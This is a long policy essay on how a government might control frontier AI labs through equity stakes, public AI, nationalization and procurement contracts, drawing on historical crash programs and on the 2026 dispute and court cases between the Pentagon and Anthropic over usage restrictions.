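Some politicians want the government to own part of the labs. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, has also shown interest in public stakes. By July, OpenAI's chief executive was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*.

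A stake that size would bring in money but little control. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion on November 19, its first day on the stock market. Five percent would have been worth about $88 billion. A 5 percent shareholder can't outvote the others, but it loses money when the share price falls, so the government would have a financial reason not to delay a dangerous model.

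### A publicly owned alternative

The state could also build its own AI, which Sitaraman and Pascal call public AI, and leave the labs privately owned. Taxpayers would fund data centers, models and applications that agencies own and run. The government would then have an alternative if a supplier refused a job or overcharged, and staff who could tell a good product from a bad one.

The proposal also includes utility-style regulation. American law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railroad that owned one could squeeze out its rivals. Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, which would break up Google's AI business, since Google does all three. They would also require suppliers to serve every customer on equal terms. After they wrote, Anthropic limited the danger from Mythos by choosing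 who could have it, which fits badly with that rule. The rule would now need an exception for hazardous models, and someone would have to decide which models qualified.

Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing and in the AI industry, thinks the plan will fail because of staffing. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood says no such people exist in AI, because anyone the government trains will soon get a better offer. In Lockwood's view, the government will keep losing talented people until it can match private pay and give strong performers a good place to work. Lockwood prefers the Energy Department's arrangement, in which the government funds national laboratories, contractors run them and computer companies help build the machines.

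For frontier models, the evidence favors Lockwood. The budget request for FASST, the Energy Department's planned AI program, was $455 million, less than a thousandth of what the cloud companies planned to spend on data centers. But much public work doesn't need a frontier model. CNAS sketches a market in which "good enough" models deliver about 80 percent of the performance for about 10 percent of the price. An agency could download an open model and run it on government machines to process benefit claims, without worrying that the supplier might withdraw it. It would need competent engineers, but not the few hundred people every lab is trying to hire. However, the leading open models were mostly Chinese when CNAS published its study in May 2026, so a secure public option might depend on better American ones.

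### Full nationalization

Under full nationalization, the state would own a lab, fund it, and decide what it trained and released. People who have recently called for this give quite different reasons.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models may never be profitable, because each is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are nearly as good. They propose that the government take over the companies if investors abandon them. It would turn the research side into something like a national laboratory and run the computing side as a utility with regulated fees. Executives would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

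Investors have not given up. At its first-day valuation, Anthropic alone would cost nearly nine times the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Investors could still give up later, but Schneier and Sanders' own reasoning then raises a difficulty. If free models trail the best by only a few months, the government could use those instead of taking on a business that loses money. A rescue would make sense mainly if the lab's research team was worth keeping together, and civil service pay would make that hard.

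In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash. Ackerman likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs can't be trusted with it. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety. That history is a reason to scrutinize such calls, but it can't show that Ackerman's is wrong.

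*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) offers a better test of the safety argument. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, so they are unlikely to favor the companies. They compare light regulation of private labs with a US national project that races to build advanced AI. They judge that the national project would reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors from high to low. But it would raise the risk of war from medium to high and make a bad regime more likely to become permanent, and the risk of losing control of the AI would stay high. Belfield ranks a national project worst for misuse, but is referring to misuse by the AI's operator, in this case the state. Moving a dangerous technology out of private hands therefore reduces some dangers and concentrates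 others. Barnett and Scher would prefer to build the means for an international halt.

#### What coercion does to a lab

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that the government could seize a lab's buildings and computers and still not get what it wanted. Much of a lab's value is know-how that its staff can't fully write down. Nobody has a settled recipe for a leading model, and a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading model and an average one. Meta hired stars from rival labs for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up when the essay appeared in 2026.

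In an imagined scenario, the government first forces Anthropic to supply an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then demands the newest model and finds that it refuses some military tasks because it was trained to. After a court fight, the lab has to retrain it. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop staying late. Three or four key researchers leave within a month, and their teams lose time reorganizing. Investors get scared, so the lab can't pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees those contracts in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

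Events in 2026 tested the early part of this scenario. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of covered government work, and the June export controls briefly took its best models offline. Anthropic kept releasing leading models and then held the largest stock market debut on record, so a public fight with the government evidently doesn't start the collapse. But nobody has yet forced a lab to retrain a model against its staff's convictions, which is when jhallard expects people to leave.

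The objection is weaker against the rescue that Schneier and Sanders propose, because employees of a failed company have already lost the value of their shares and some might welcome a public mission. It is strongest against seizing a healthy lab whose staff have offers from its competitors.

### Matching the option to the purpose

The starting times below are rough estimates, based on the cases of 2026 where there are any.

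| Option | Who controls the model | Who pays | How soon it could start | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | The lab | Mostly the lab | Weeks | The lab withdraws, or officials replace consent with pressure |
| Purchase | The lab, within a contract | The agency | Weeks to months | Dependence on a supplier that may refuse some uses |
| Public-private partnership | Shared, with government likely to have the last word | Both | A year or more | Delay, cost overruns and disputes over who decides |
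| Soft nationalization | The lab, subject to growing official consent | Mostly the lab | Days for one order, years for a full system | Control that nobody has clearly defined |
| Publicly owned alternative | The government | Taxpayers | Months with an open model, years with a new one | Too few skilled staff to stay near the frontier |
| Full nationalization | The government | Taxpayers, or shareholders if the state does not compensate them | Unclear, with lawsuits likely | The best people leave and the lab falls behind |

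Voluntary cooperation is the better choice when the lab and the government want the same result and a broken promise would do limited harm. Checking a model for nuclear secrets is one example, since no lab gains by leaking them. Buying from the labs works when several of them sell an adequate product and their terms allow the intended use, as is the case for most of what civilian agencies do.

A partnership is slow to start, but it is worth the delay when each side has something the other can't buy. A training site, for example, may need both a lab's engineers and protection from foreign intelligence services. Because the first models will arrive late, a partnership suits needs that will last for years.

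Binding controls are justified when harm would fall on people outside a lab and the lab would lose business by preventing it. The clearest case is requiring labs to report on their internal models.

A public alternative makes sense for work that no customer will fund and that a model somewhat behind the frontier can do. Even a small one would give the government its own engineers who can judge what the labs offer, and every other option requires that expertise. Full nationalization is hard to justify unless a lab is failing anyway or has become so dominant and dangerous that weaker controls can't restrain it. Even then, it is justified only if enough of the lab's staff would stay.

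Most of the looser options depend on having several labs. CNAS describes how recursive self-improvement could let one lab turn a small lead into a monopoly. An agency that disliked the monopolist's terms would then have no other supplier, and the company would be well placed to resist regulation because society would depend on it. The government would have more reason to tighten its control but less power to do so, so officials who prefer a loose tie have an interest in preserving competition.

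## What earlier crash programs show about speed

People who want Washington to move faster on AI often ask for a new Manhattan Project. The original is one of four cases in which the government had a pressing goal and companies or universities had most of the people who could meet it. The others are the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran civilian research for the military in World War II; a NASA program that paid companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station; and Operation Warp Speed, the effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

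| | OSRD | Manhattan Project | NASA commercial cargo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | June 27, 1940 | August 1942, under the Army | August 2006, first agreements | May 15, 2020 |
| First working result | Radar sets on test, January 1941 | Bomb test, July 16, 1945 | Capsule reaches the station, May 2012 | First shots, December 14, 2020 |
| Time between | About 6 months | 35 months | 69 months | 7 months |
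| Federal money | $536 million | About $2 billion | About $700 million for development | $13 billion by the end of 2020 |
| Contract form | Short, renewable research contracts | Costs plus a fixed fee | Fixed payments for milestones | Development awards and advance purchases |
| Who kept the patents | Usually companies, but the government in sensitive fields | The government | The companies | Mostly the companies |
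| Who could stop the work | OSRD's director | The president and the Army | NASA could stop paying | The paying agencies, or the drug regulator |

The two fastest programs, radar and Warp Speed, had a head start. Physicists already understood the basic science of radar in 1940. Chinese researchers posted the coronavirus's genetic sequence four months before Warp Speed began, and publicly funded research had helped develop the vaccine technology years earlier. The bomb took longer partly because nobody had yet produced a controlled chain reaction.

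### Starting before the contract was ready

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how OSRD worked. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, took a proposal to President Roosevelt in June 1940. About two weeks later, Roosevelt created a research committee with eight members, no other staff and money from the president's discretionary budget. The committee grew into OSRD the following year.

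Scientists and military officers drafted each project together, the committee voted weekly, and Bush made the final decision. A project could pass review within a week. The contractor then usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT opened on this basis in November 1940 and was testing radar from the university's roofs by January. Setting up a project still took time, but the research went ahead in the meantime.

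The contracts were simple. A contractor agreed to study a problem and report by a certain date, and chose its own methods. Contracts often ran for only six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would renew them if the work went well, so Bush could end a weak project by letting its contract lapse.

Patents caused more trouble because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, and a competitor might have received a license to use the results when they did not. After long negotiations, companies got the first right to patent, and the government got a free, permanent license for military and defense purposes. Officials had wanted a license for every government use. Even in wartime, companies limited what the state could do with research it had paid for, but they did this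 to protect their civilian markets and did not restrict how the military fought.

The government kept stronger rights in medicine, in atomic fission and at the big university laboratories it had equipped. These rights may have deterred some drug companies from signing contracts for malaria research. OSRD let companies submit compounds in confidence, and more than 100 companies and institutions contributed information.

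OSRD also failed at times. Its costly attempt to make synthetic penicillin produced nothing usable during the war, and its best malaria drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the troops, who took a drug already on the market. The famous successes therefore make the whole portfolio look faster than it was. Critics also complained that the program was a way for a small group of scientists to get money and authority outside the established channels. "That, in fact, is exactly what it was," Bush later wrote, in a passage quoted in Gross and Sampat (2021), *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*. He thought there was no other way to start quickly on a large enough scale.

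### DuPont's one-dollar fee

OSRD spent $19 million on fission research and handed the program to the Army in May 1943. The Army needed factories, so it relied on industrial contractors. DuPont, the chemical company, designed and built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The government covered DuPont's costs and paid it a one-dollar fee, and DuPont gave up any patents. The company accepted these terms because it had been accused of profiteering after World War I and wanted to avoid a repeat.

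Buchanan and Collins cite DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler as companies that profited by helping the Manhattan Project. They want to reassure AI executives that working with Washington pays. DuPont's fee does not support the claim, though the company may have gained in other ways.

Paying DuPont's costs made sense because nobody could have set a fair price for a kind of plant that had never been built. It also let DuPont use its own judgment. The physicists planned for about 1,500 fuel tubes in each reactor, and DuPont's engineers made room for 2,004. When the first reactor shut down in September 1944 because a fission product was absorbing neutrons, the extra tubes supplied enough fuel to keep it running. An order requiring DuPont to build only what the physicists had designed would have produced a worse reactor.

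The Manhattan Project proved harder to stop than to start. The Army had rushed because it feared a German bomb, but work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first test.

### NASA's cargo program was cheap but slow

NASA planned to retire the space shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In August 2006 it signed agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, which also had to raise private money. NASA paid a fixed sum for each milestone a company reached. The company covered any cost overruns, owned its designs and could sell launches to other customers.

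NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler in October 2007 because the company had failed to raise enough money. NASA had paid it about $32 million, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences. In December 2008, NASA ordered 20 cargo flights from SpaceX and Orbital for $3.5 billion, although neither had yet reached the International Space Station. SpaceX reached it in 2012, more than two years behind its original schedule, and Orbital followed in 2013.

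This is the closest of the four cases to frontier AI, because private investors paid for much of the development and the companies had other customers. NASA got two suppliers at a low price, but the model is a poor guide to moving quickly. NASA's only way to stop the work was to withhold its own payments, and a company with enough private money could have carried on without them, as any leading AI lab could today.

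### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed was a partnership between the Pentagon and the health department. It backed six companies using three kinds of vaccine technology, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors. Companies combined or overlapped stages of their trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they had the results. If a vaccine had failed, much of the money spent manufacturing it would have been wasted. The companies still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials. The first two vaccines were about 95 percent effective.

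The government also removed obstacles outside the laboratory. It gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, sped up visas for technicians and arranged for 16 Pentagon staff to help with quality control at two factories.

The first shots came slightly ahead of the January 2021 target, but mass supply took longer. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses toward a goal of 300 million. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that state officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. OSRD had a similar problem with radar, because soldiers misused the new equipment until scientists went into the field with it. An AI program could likewise deliver a capable model to an agency that was not ready to use it.

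### What research contracts do over time

These cases can't show whether public contracts have lasting effects, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied that question with records of 2,254 OSRD contracts. They compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 across clusters, meaning one field of technology in one county. Their main equation was:

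ln(P*ict*) = Σ*t* β*t* · ln(R*ic*) · Year*t* + α*ic* + δ*t* + ε*ict*

P is the number of patents in county *i*, technology *c* and year *t*. R is the share of the cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded. The α terms remove permanent differences between clusters, the δ terms remove nationwide changes from year to year, and ε is the remaining error. Each β measures how strongly patenting in a given year was tied to the wartime share, compared with 1930.

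Clusters that later got more work from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) grew no faster than the others before 1940, but faster afterward. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

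OSRD did not choose places at random, so patenting might have grown in some of them anyway, though the matching trends before the war make that less likely. Researchers may also have moved from one county to another, widening the gap between places without adding as much to the national total. But Gross and Sampat found that American patenting in these fields grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, which suggests that relocation does not explain all of the gain.

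Lasting growth came slowly. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, patenting surged during World War II, fell back to its old level and took off only in the 1950s. AI already has rich private clusters, so public contracts would probably have a more lasting influence in fields that investors neglect.

#### Letting companies propose the idea

Another study tested how the government should ask for new technology. The Air Force gives research awards to small companies. It traditionally specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

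*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the award. This method is called regression discontinuity. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

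| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|
| A military contract outside the small-business program | Up 11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points |

Awards for specified products had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They mainly made a company more likely to win another award from the same program.

The open competition also benefited companies that had previously applied to the traditional one, so the younger companies it attracted do not fully explain its success. Traditional awards also increased patenting more when their topics were less specific. Rathje worked for the Air Force, so the study was not fully independent, but the sharp cutoff left little room to favor the new program.

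Howell and colleagues think an open award helps because investors see it as a sign that a very large customer is interested. Anthropic and OpenAI don't need that signal, but their smaller customers might, such as a startup using a frontier model to repair hospital software. Officials could also learn from open awards about uses of AI they would not have known to request. OSRD's contracts had a similar advantage because they set the problem and left the method open.

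### What made the fast programs fast

OSRD had essentially one customer, the military, whose officers could say what they needed, test it and order its use. Warp Speed had one main buyer but millions of users, and distribution through the states was much less orderly than development. In AI, governments are a small part of the market. OSRD's total budget was worth a little over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, a tiny fraction of what the big cloud companies planned to spend on data centers in 2026. The federal government can't set the industry's priorities by outspending everyone else, but it can be the dominant buyer in a narrow area, such as models for classified work.

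A guaranteed purchase helps when companies fear that nobody will buy the result. Warp Speed's advance orders removed that risk for vaccine makers, and NASA's order for 20 flights did the same for rocket companies. General-purpose AI models already have plenty of buyers, so a promise to buy them would do little to speed up their development. It could do more for tools that protect small water utilities, which may be too poor to attract a lab's attention.

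The atomic bomb program saved time by pursuing several methods at once. Nobody knew the best way to make the fuel, so OSRD backed five methods, and three were still in use when the Army took over. AI companies already pursue different approaches in parallel without public money. But Bush could close the losing projects and make the others share what they had learned. No one has that authority over rival AI labs, so their parallel efforts are also a race. OSRD's medical committee obtained antitrust waivers so that penicillin makers could cooperate, which is a precedent for the narrower waiver some labs now want. Penicillin also shows a drawback of parallel efforts, because companies reportedly hesitated to build factories for the natural drug while a synthetic one might still make them worthless.

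Finally, each program had a clear endpoint, such as a bomb that exploded or a vaccine that passed its trials. Frontier AI has no such endpoint, and at their mid-2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about eleven leading models in the seven months Warp Speed needed to deliver its first shots. But some parts of the problem can be finished, such as repairing the known flaws in a list of hospital systems. That task would suit a crash program much better than "winning" at AI or making it safe in general.

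The fast programs' use of new or small agencies carries over more easily. OSRD was new, and most of Warp Speed's money went through a small biomedical agency instead of the much larger National Institutes of Health. Gross and Sampat suggest that established agencies find it harder to change direction quickly. CAISI is small enough to fit this pattern, but at OSRD Bush also had a nearly unlimited budget and direct access to the president.

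### Does the state always take control?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that governments take authority over the security uses of every dual-use technology that changes the balance of state power. Grogan cites nuclear weapons, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and expects AI to follow. If that is right, state control of AI will come whatever officials do, and they need only decide how to manage it.

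The claim may mean only that governments control what they use for their own security, which is nearly always true because an army sets the rules for its own secret networks. But we can infer little from this about whether the state will control a lab or what the lab sells to everyone else.

The stronger meaning is that the state gains control of the technology itself, and cryptography is a counterexample. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper chip, a device that would have let officials recover the keys to private messages. Few people wanted the chip, and by 2000 the government had abandoned it and relaxed most of the export rules. Today ordinary phones use strong encryption. The National Security Agency still approves the codes that protect American secrets, so cryptography supports only the weaker claim. Grogan concedes that cryptography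 spread "beyond regulatory reach" but still counts it as a case of state control.

Starlink is a partial counterexample, even though its use was military. It stayed in private hands while Ukraine's army relied on it, although the Pentagon later gained more influence by paying for service.

Grogan also argues that open models strengthen governments because no supplier can withdraw them. But a foreign army or a criminal group can download the same model, so although a state controls its own use of an open model, it has less control over how others use it.

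Part of Grogan's case against relying on Anthropic was financial. Grogan attributed the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026 to investors who were also its suppliers, and expected public markets to value it lower. In November they valued it at more than four times that amount. This weakens the prediction that commercial labs would lose their independence because their business was failing, though it doesn't settle who should control military AI.

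Nuclear weapons were easier to control than encryption because they need scarce material and large plants, while anyone can copy code. Frontier AI resembles both. Training a leading model takes scarce chips and enormous data centers, which a government can find and regulate. But a finished model is a file, and once someone publishes it or a rival releases an open model of similar ability, there is little left to control. A government that wants a say over a model therefore has to act while only a few companies can build one like it, and in 2026 that period often lasted only months.

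## Writing the contract, and what happens when it fails

While only a few companies can build frontier models, buying one is often the fastest way for a government to get a say over it. The official in charge has to choose a form of contract, then agree with the lab on price, new versions, inspection, disputes, termination and permitted uses. Most of these clauses resemble those in any large software purchase. The clause on permitted uses is harder, and in early 2026 a disagreement over it ended the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic and led to a court fight between them.

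### Three ways to buy

Ordinary procurement follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common rulebook for purchases. An agency writes down what it needs, invites bids, scores them against published criteria and signs with the winner. This often takes most of a year, and a losing bidder who protests to Congress's auditors can delay the work by up to 100 more days. An agency that already has a contract with a cloud company or reseller can order a model through it much sooner, sometimes within weeks. Either way, the agency gets strong standard terms, including the right to end the contract whenever that suits the government.

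A prototype agreement, known at the Pentagon as an "other transaction", falls outside most of that rulebook. Congress lets the Pentagon use one to develop or try out something new, and the two sides write nearly every clause themselves. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, aims to sign within 60 to 90 days. The agency can go straight to a larger production contract if it held a competition at the start and the prototype works. But many standard clauses don't apply automatically, so the agreement may have no procedure for disputes unless someone adds one.

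The Pentagon used this form for its best-known frontier AI purchases. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's was to last two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The full amount was not guaranteed, and OpenAI's agreement began with a commitment of just under $2 million.

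The third route is a government-wide discount. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, negotiates one offer that all of them can use. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access for $1. Once GSA has a deal, an agency can order in days or weeks, but it gets the terms GSA negotiated and may still have to wait for security approval. This route suits office work better than unusual or secret work.

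### The routine clauses

A lab that charges an agency $1 for the first year is making an investment. Staff get used to the lab's model and build their work around it, and the agency then has to renew at whatever the lab charges. The agency should agree on a renewal price before the first year starts. Labs also commonly charge by the amount of text a model processes, so the agency needs a limit on the total bill as well as on the rate.

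Money gives the government little leverage over a leading lab, which can afford to walk away from a contract over a clause it dislikes. The $200 million ceiling is about 0.01% of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading.

New versions are harder to handle in a contract than price. A contract for one named model is out of date within months, but a contract for whatever model is newest lets the lab change something the agency depends on. The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic dealt with this fairly well. Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. It had to train a new model to replace the old one, and the cloud company and the Pentagon tested each replacement before anyone used it on real work. An agency with this arrangement can refuse an upgrade, but it should also agree with the lab on how long it may keep the old version.

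Both sides have reason to inspect. The government wants to test the model and learn what has changed, while the lab wants to know whether the government is keeping to the permitted uses. On Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, a monitoring tool gave each request a risk score. Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the requests, so it had no way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the agreed limits. An agency's inspector general could check the logs instead and tell the lab only whether the agency had kept to the limits.

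An ordinary contractor with a dispute files a claim with the contracting officer and can then appeal to a special board or a court. That process was meant for arguments over money and can take years. A commander who needs to know whether an operation falls within a banned category may have only hours. A frontier AI contract needs a faster procedure for such questions, with named people on both sides who are cleared to discuss classified work.

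### Who decides what a model may do

The Pentagon prefers a clause that allows it to use a model for "all lawful purposes". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A lab's usual alternative is a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do.

The best case for the Pentagon's wording is that elected officials, unlike vendors, answer for military decisions. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do. If each lab added its own limits, a commander using several models would have to remember several sets of rules, and might have to ask a company to explain one during an operation. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that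 an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates too much uncertainty.

The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses Anthropic objected to. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Even if a ban on these uses would not stop the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do, someone would have to decide whether a particular search of phone records counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon did not want to share that decision with a vendor.

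Anthropic made two different arguments. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the company based its limits on knowing how its models behave and where they fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A crane maker sets a maximum load for much the same reason. The argument is strong, but it holds only until models improve, and the government can test the claim itself. A clause could have lifted the limit once a model passed an agreed test.

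Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. An agency can lawfully obtain many separate records about people, and AI makes it practical to combine them into a detailed picture of nearly everyone, which legislators did not foresee. What counts as lawful can also change without a vote in Congress. For example, no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main safeguard is a Pentagon directive requiring appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

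The surveillance argument concerns citizens' rights more than the product, so a vendor making it comes closer to making public policy. Fried's objection to vendors making such judgments is therefore stronger here than for weapons, although the Pentagon could still buy from another lab. A statute defining both uses would mostly end the dispute, because "all lawful purposes" would then be subject to its limits.

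### OpenAI's three restrictions

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the contract bars the Pentagon from using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or making high-stakes automated decisions.

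The July 8 statement introduced a set of National Security Principles that apply to all of OpenAI's present and future work in national security and law enforcement. David Kris, who once ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, advised on them, and OpenAI consulted its employees. The company emphasizes democratic accountability and meaningful human judgment. It thinks companies should inform the most consequential decisions about military AI but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

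OpenAI's first two restrictions sound almost identical to the ones over which Anthropic lost its contract, but the wording may differ. A ban on mass domestic surveillance could cover only what is already illegal, which would add nothing to "all lawful purposes", or it could go further. OpenAI's statement summarizes each restriction in a phrase, without the contract language or any indication of who interprets it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won Anthropic's former customer.

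If OpenAI's limits are weaker than they sound, the Pentagon was consistent and chose a supplier that accepted its terms. But if they are as strong as Anthropic's, it is hard to believe that the limits themselves made Anthropic a security risk.

### How the Anthropic talks failed

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for them to allow analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

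Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded emails and draft language from December 4 to March 4. Judge Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout, but two episodes did damage. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant this as a concession, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in approving operations.

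The other episode followed the January 3 American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a defense contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic later gave the court news reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

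When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

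#### What the Defense Production Act could have done

The act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

It is less clear that the president can also rewrite the terms of sale. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms and that it had never sold Claude without them. The government could have replied that it wanted the model it already had, with only the contractual limits removed. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court had to decide which argument was right.

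Compelling Anthropic would have gained the Pentagon less than it seemed. The two limits on Claude Gov were contractual, Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, and the Pentagon already had a working copy. It needed Anthropic's cooperation mainly for the next version, and jhallard expects the best people to leave a lab that is forced to train a new model against its staff's wishes.

### Two designations under two laws

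Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would get six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

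Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterward, on March 3, under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until March 19.

Both laws let officials exclude a supplier to protect the government's technology from interference, but differences between them largely explain the court rulings.

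| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Less drastic measures | Officials must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
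| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it |
| Outcome by November 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, with a rehearing petition pending |

An agency normally needs neither law to stop buying from a company. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

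### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes her examples of how far the measures reached. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design a website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defense contractor. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

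On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The company lost only its argument that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

Lin's ruling on free speech depended on the government's motives. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the government's own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. Michael, in the four-page memo that was the only analysis behind the designation, cited the company's growing hostility in the press as a reason its risk level had risen.

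The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years and was penalized only when it refused the contract term. That is a reasonable point about timing, but the government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the supposed risk, and the refusal can't fully explain the designation.

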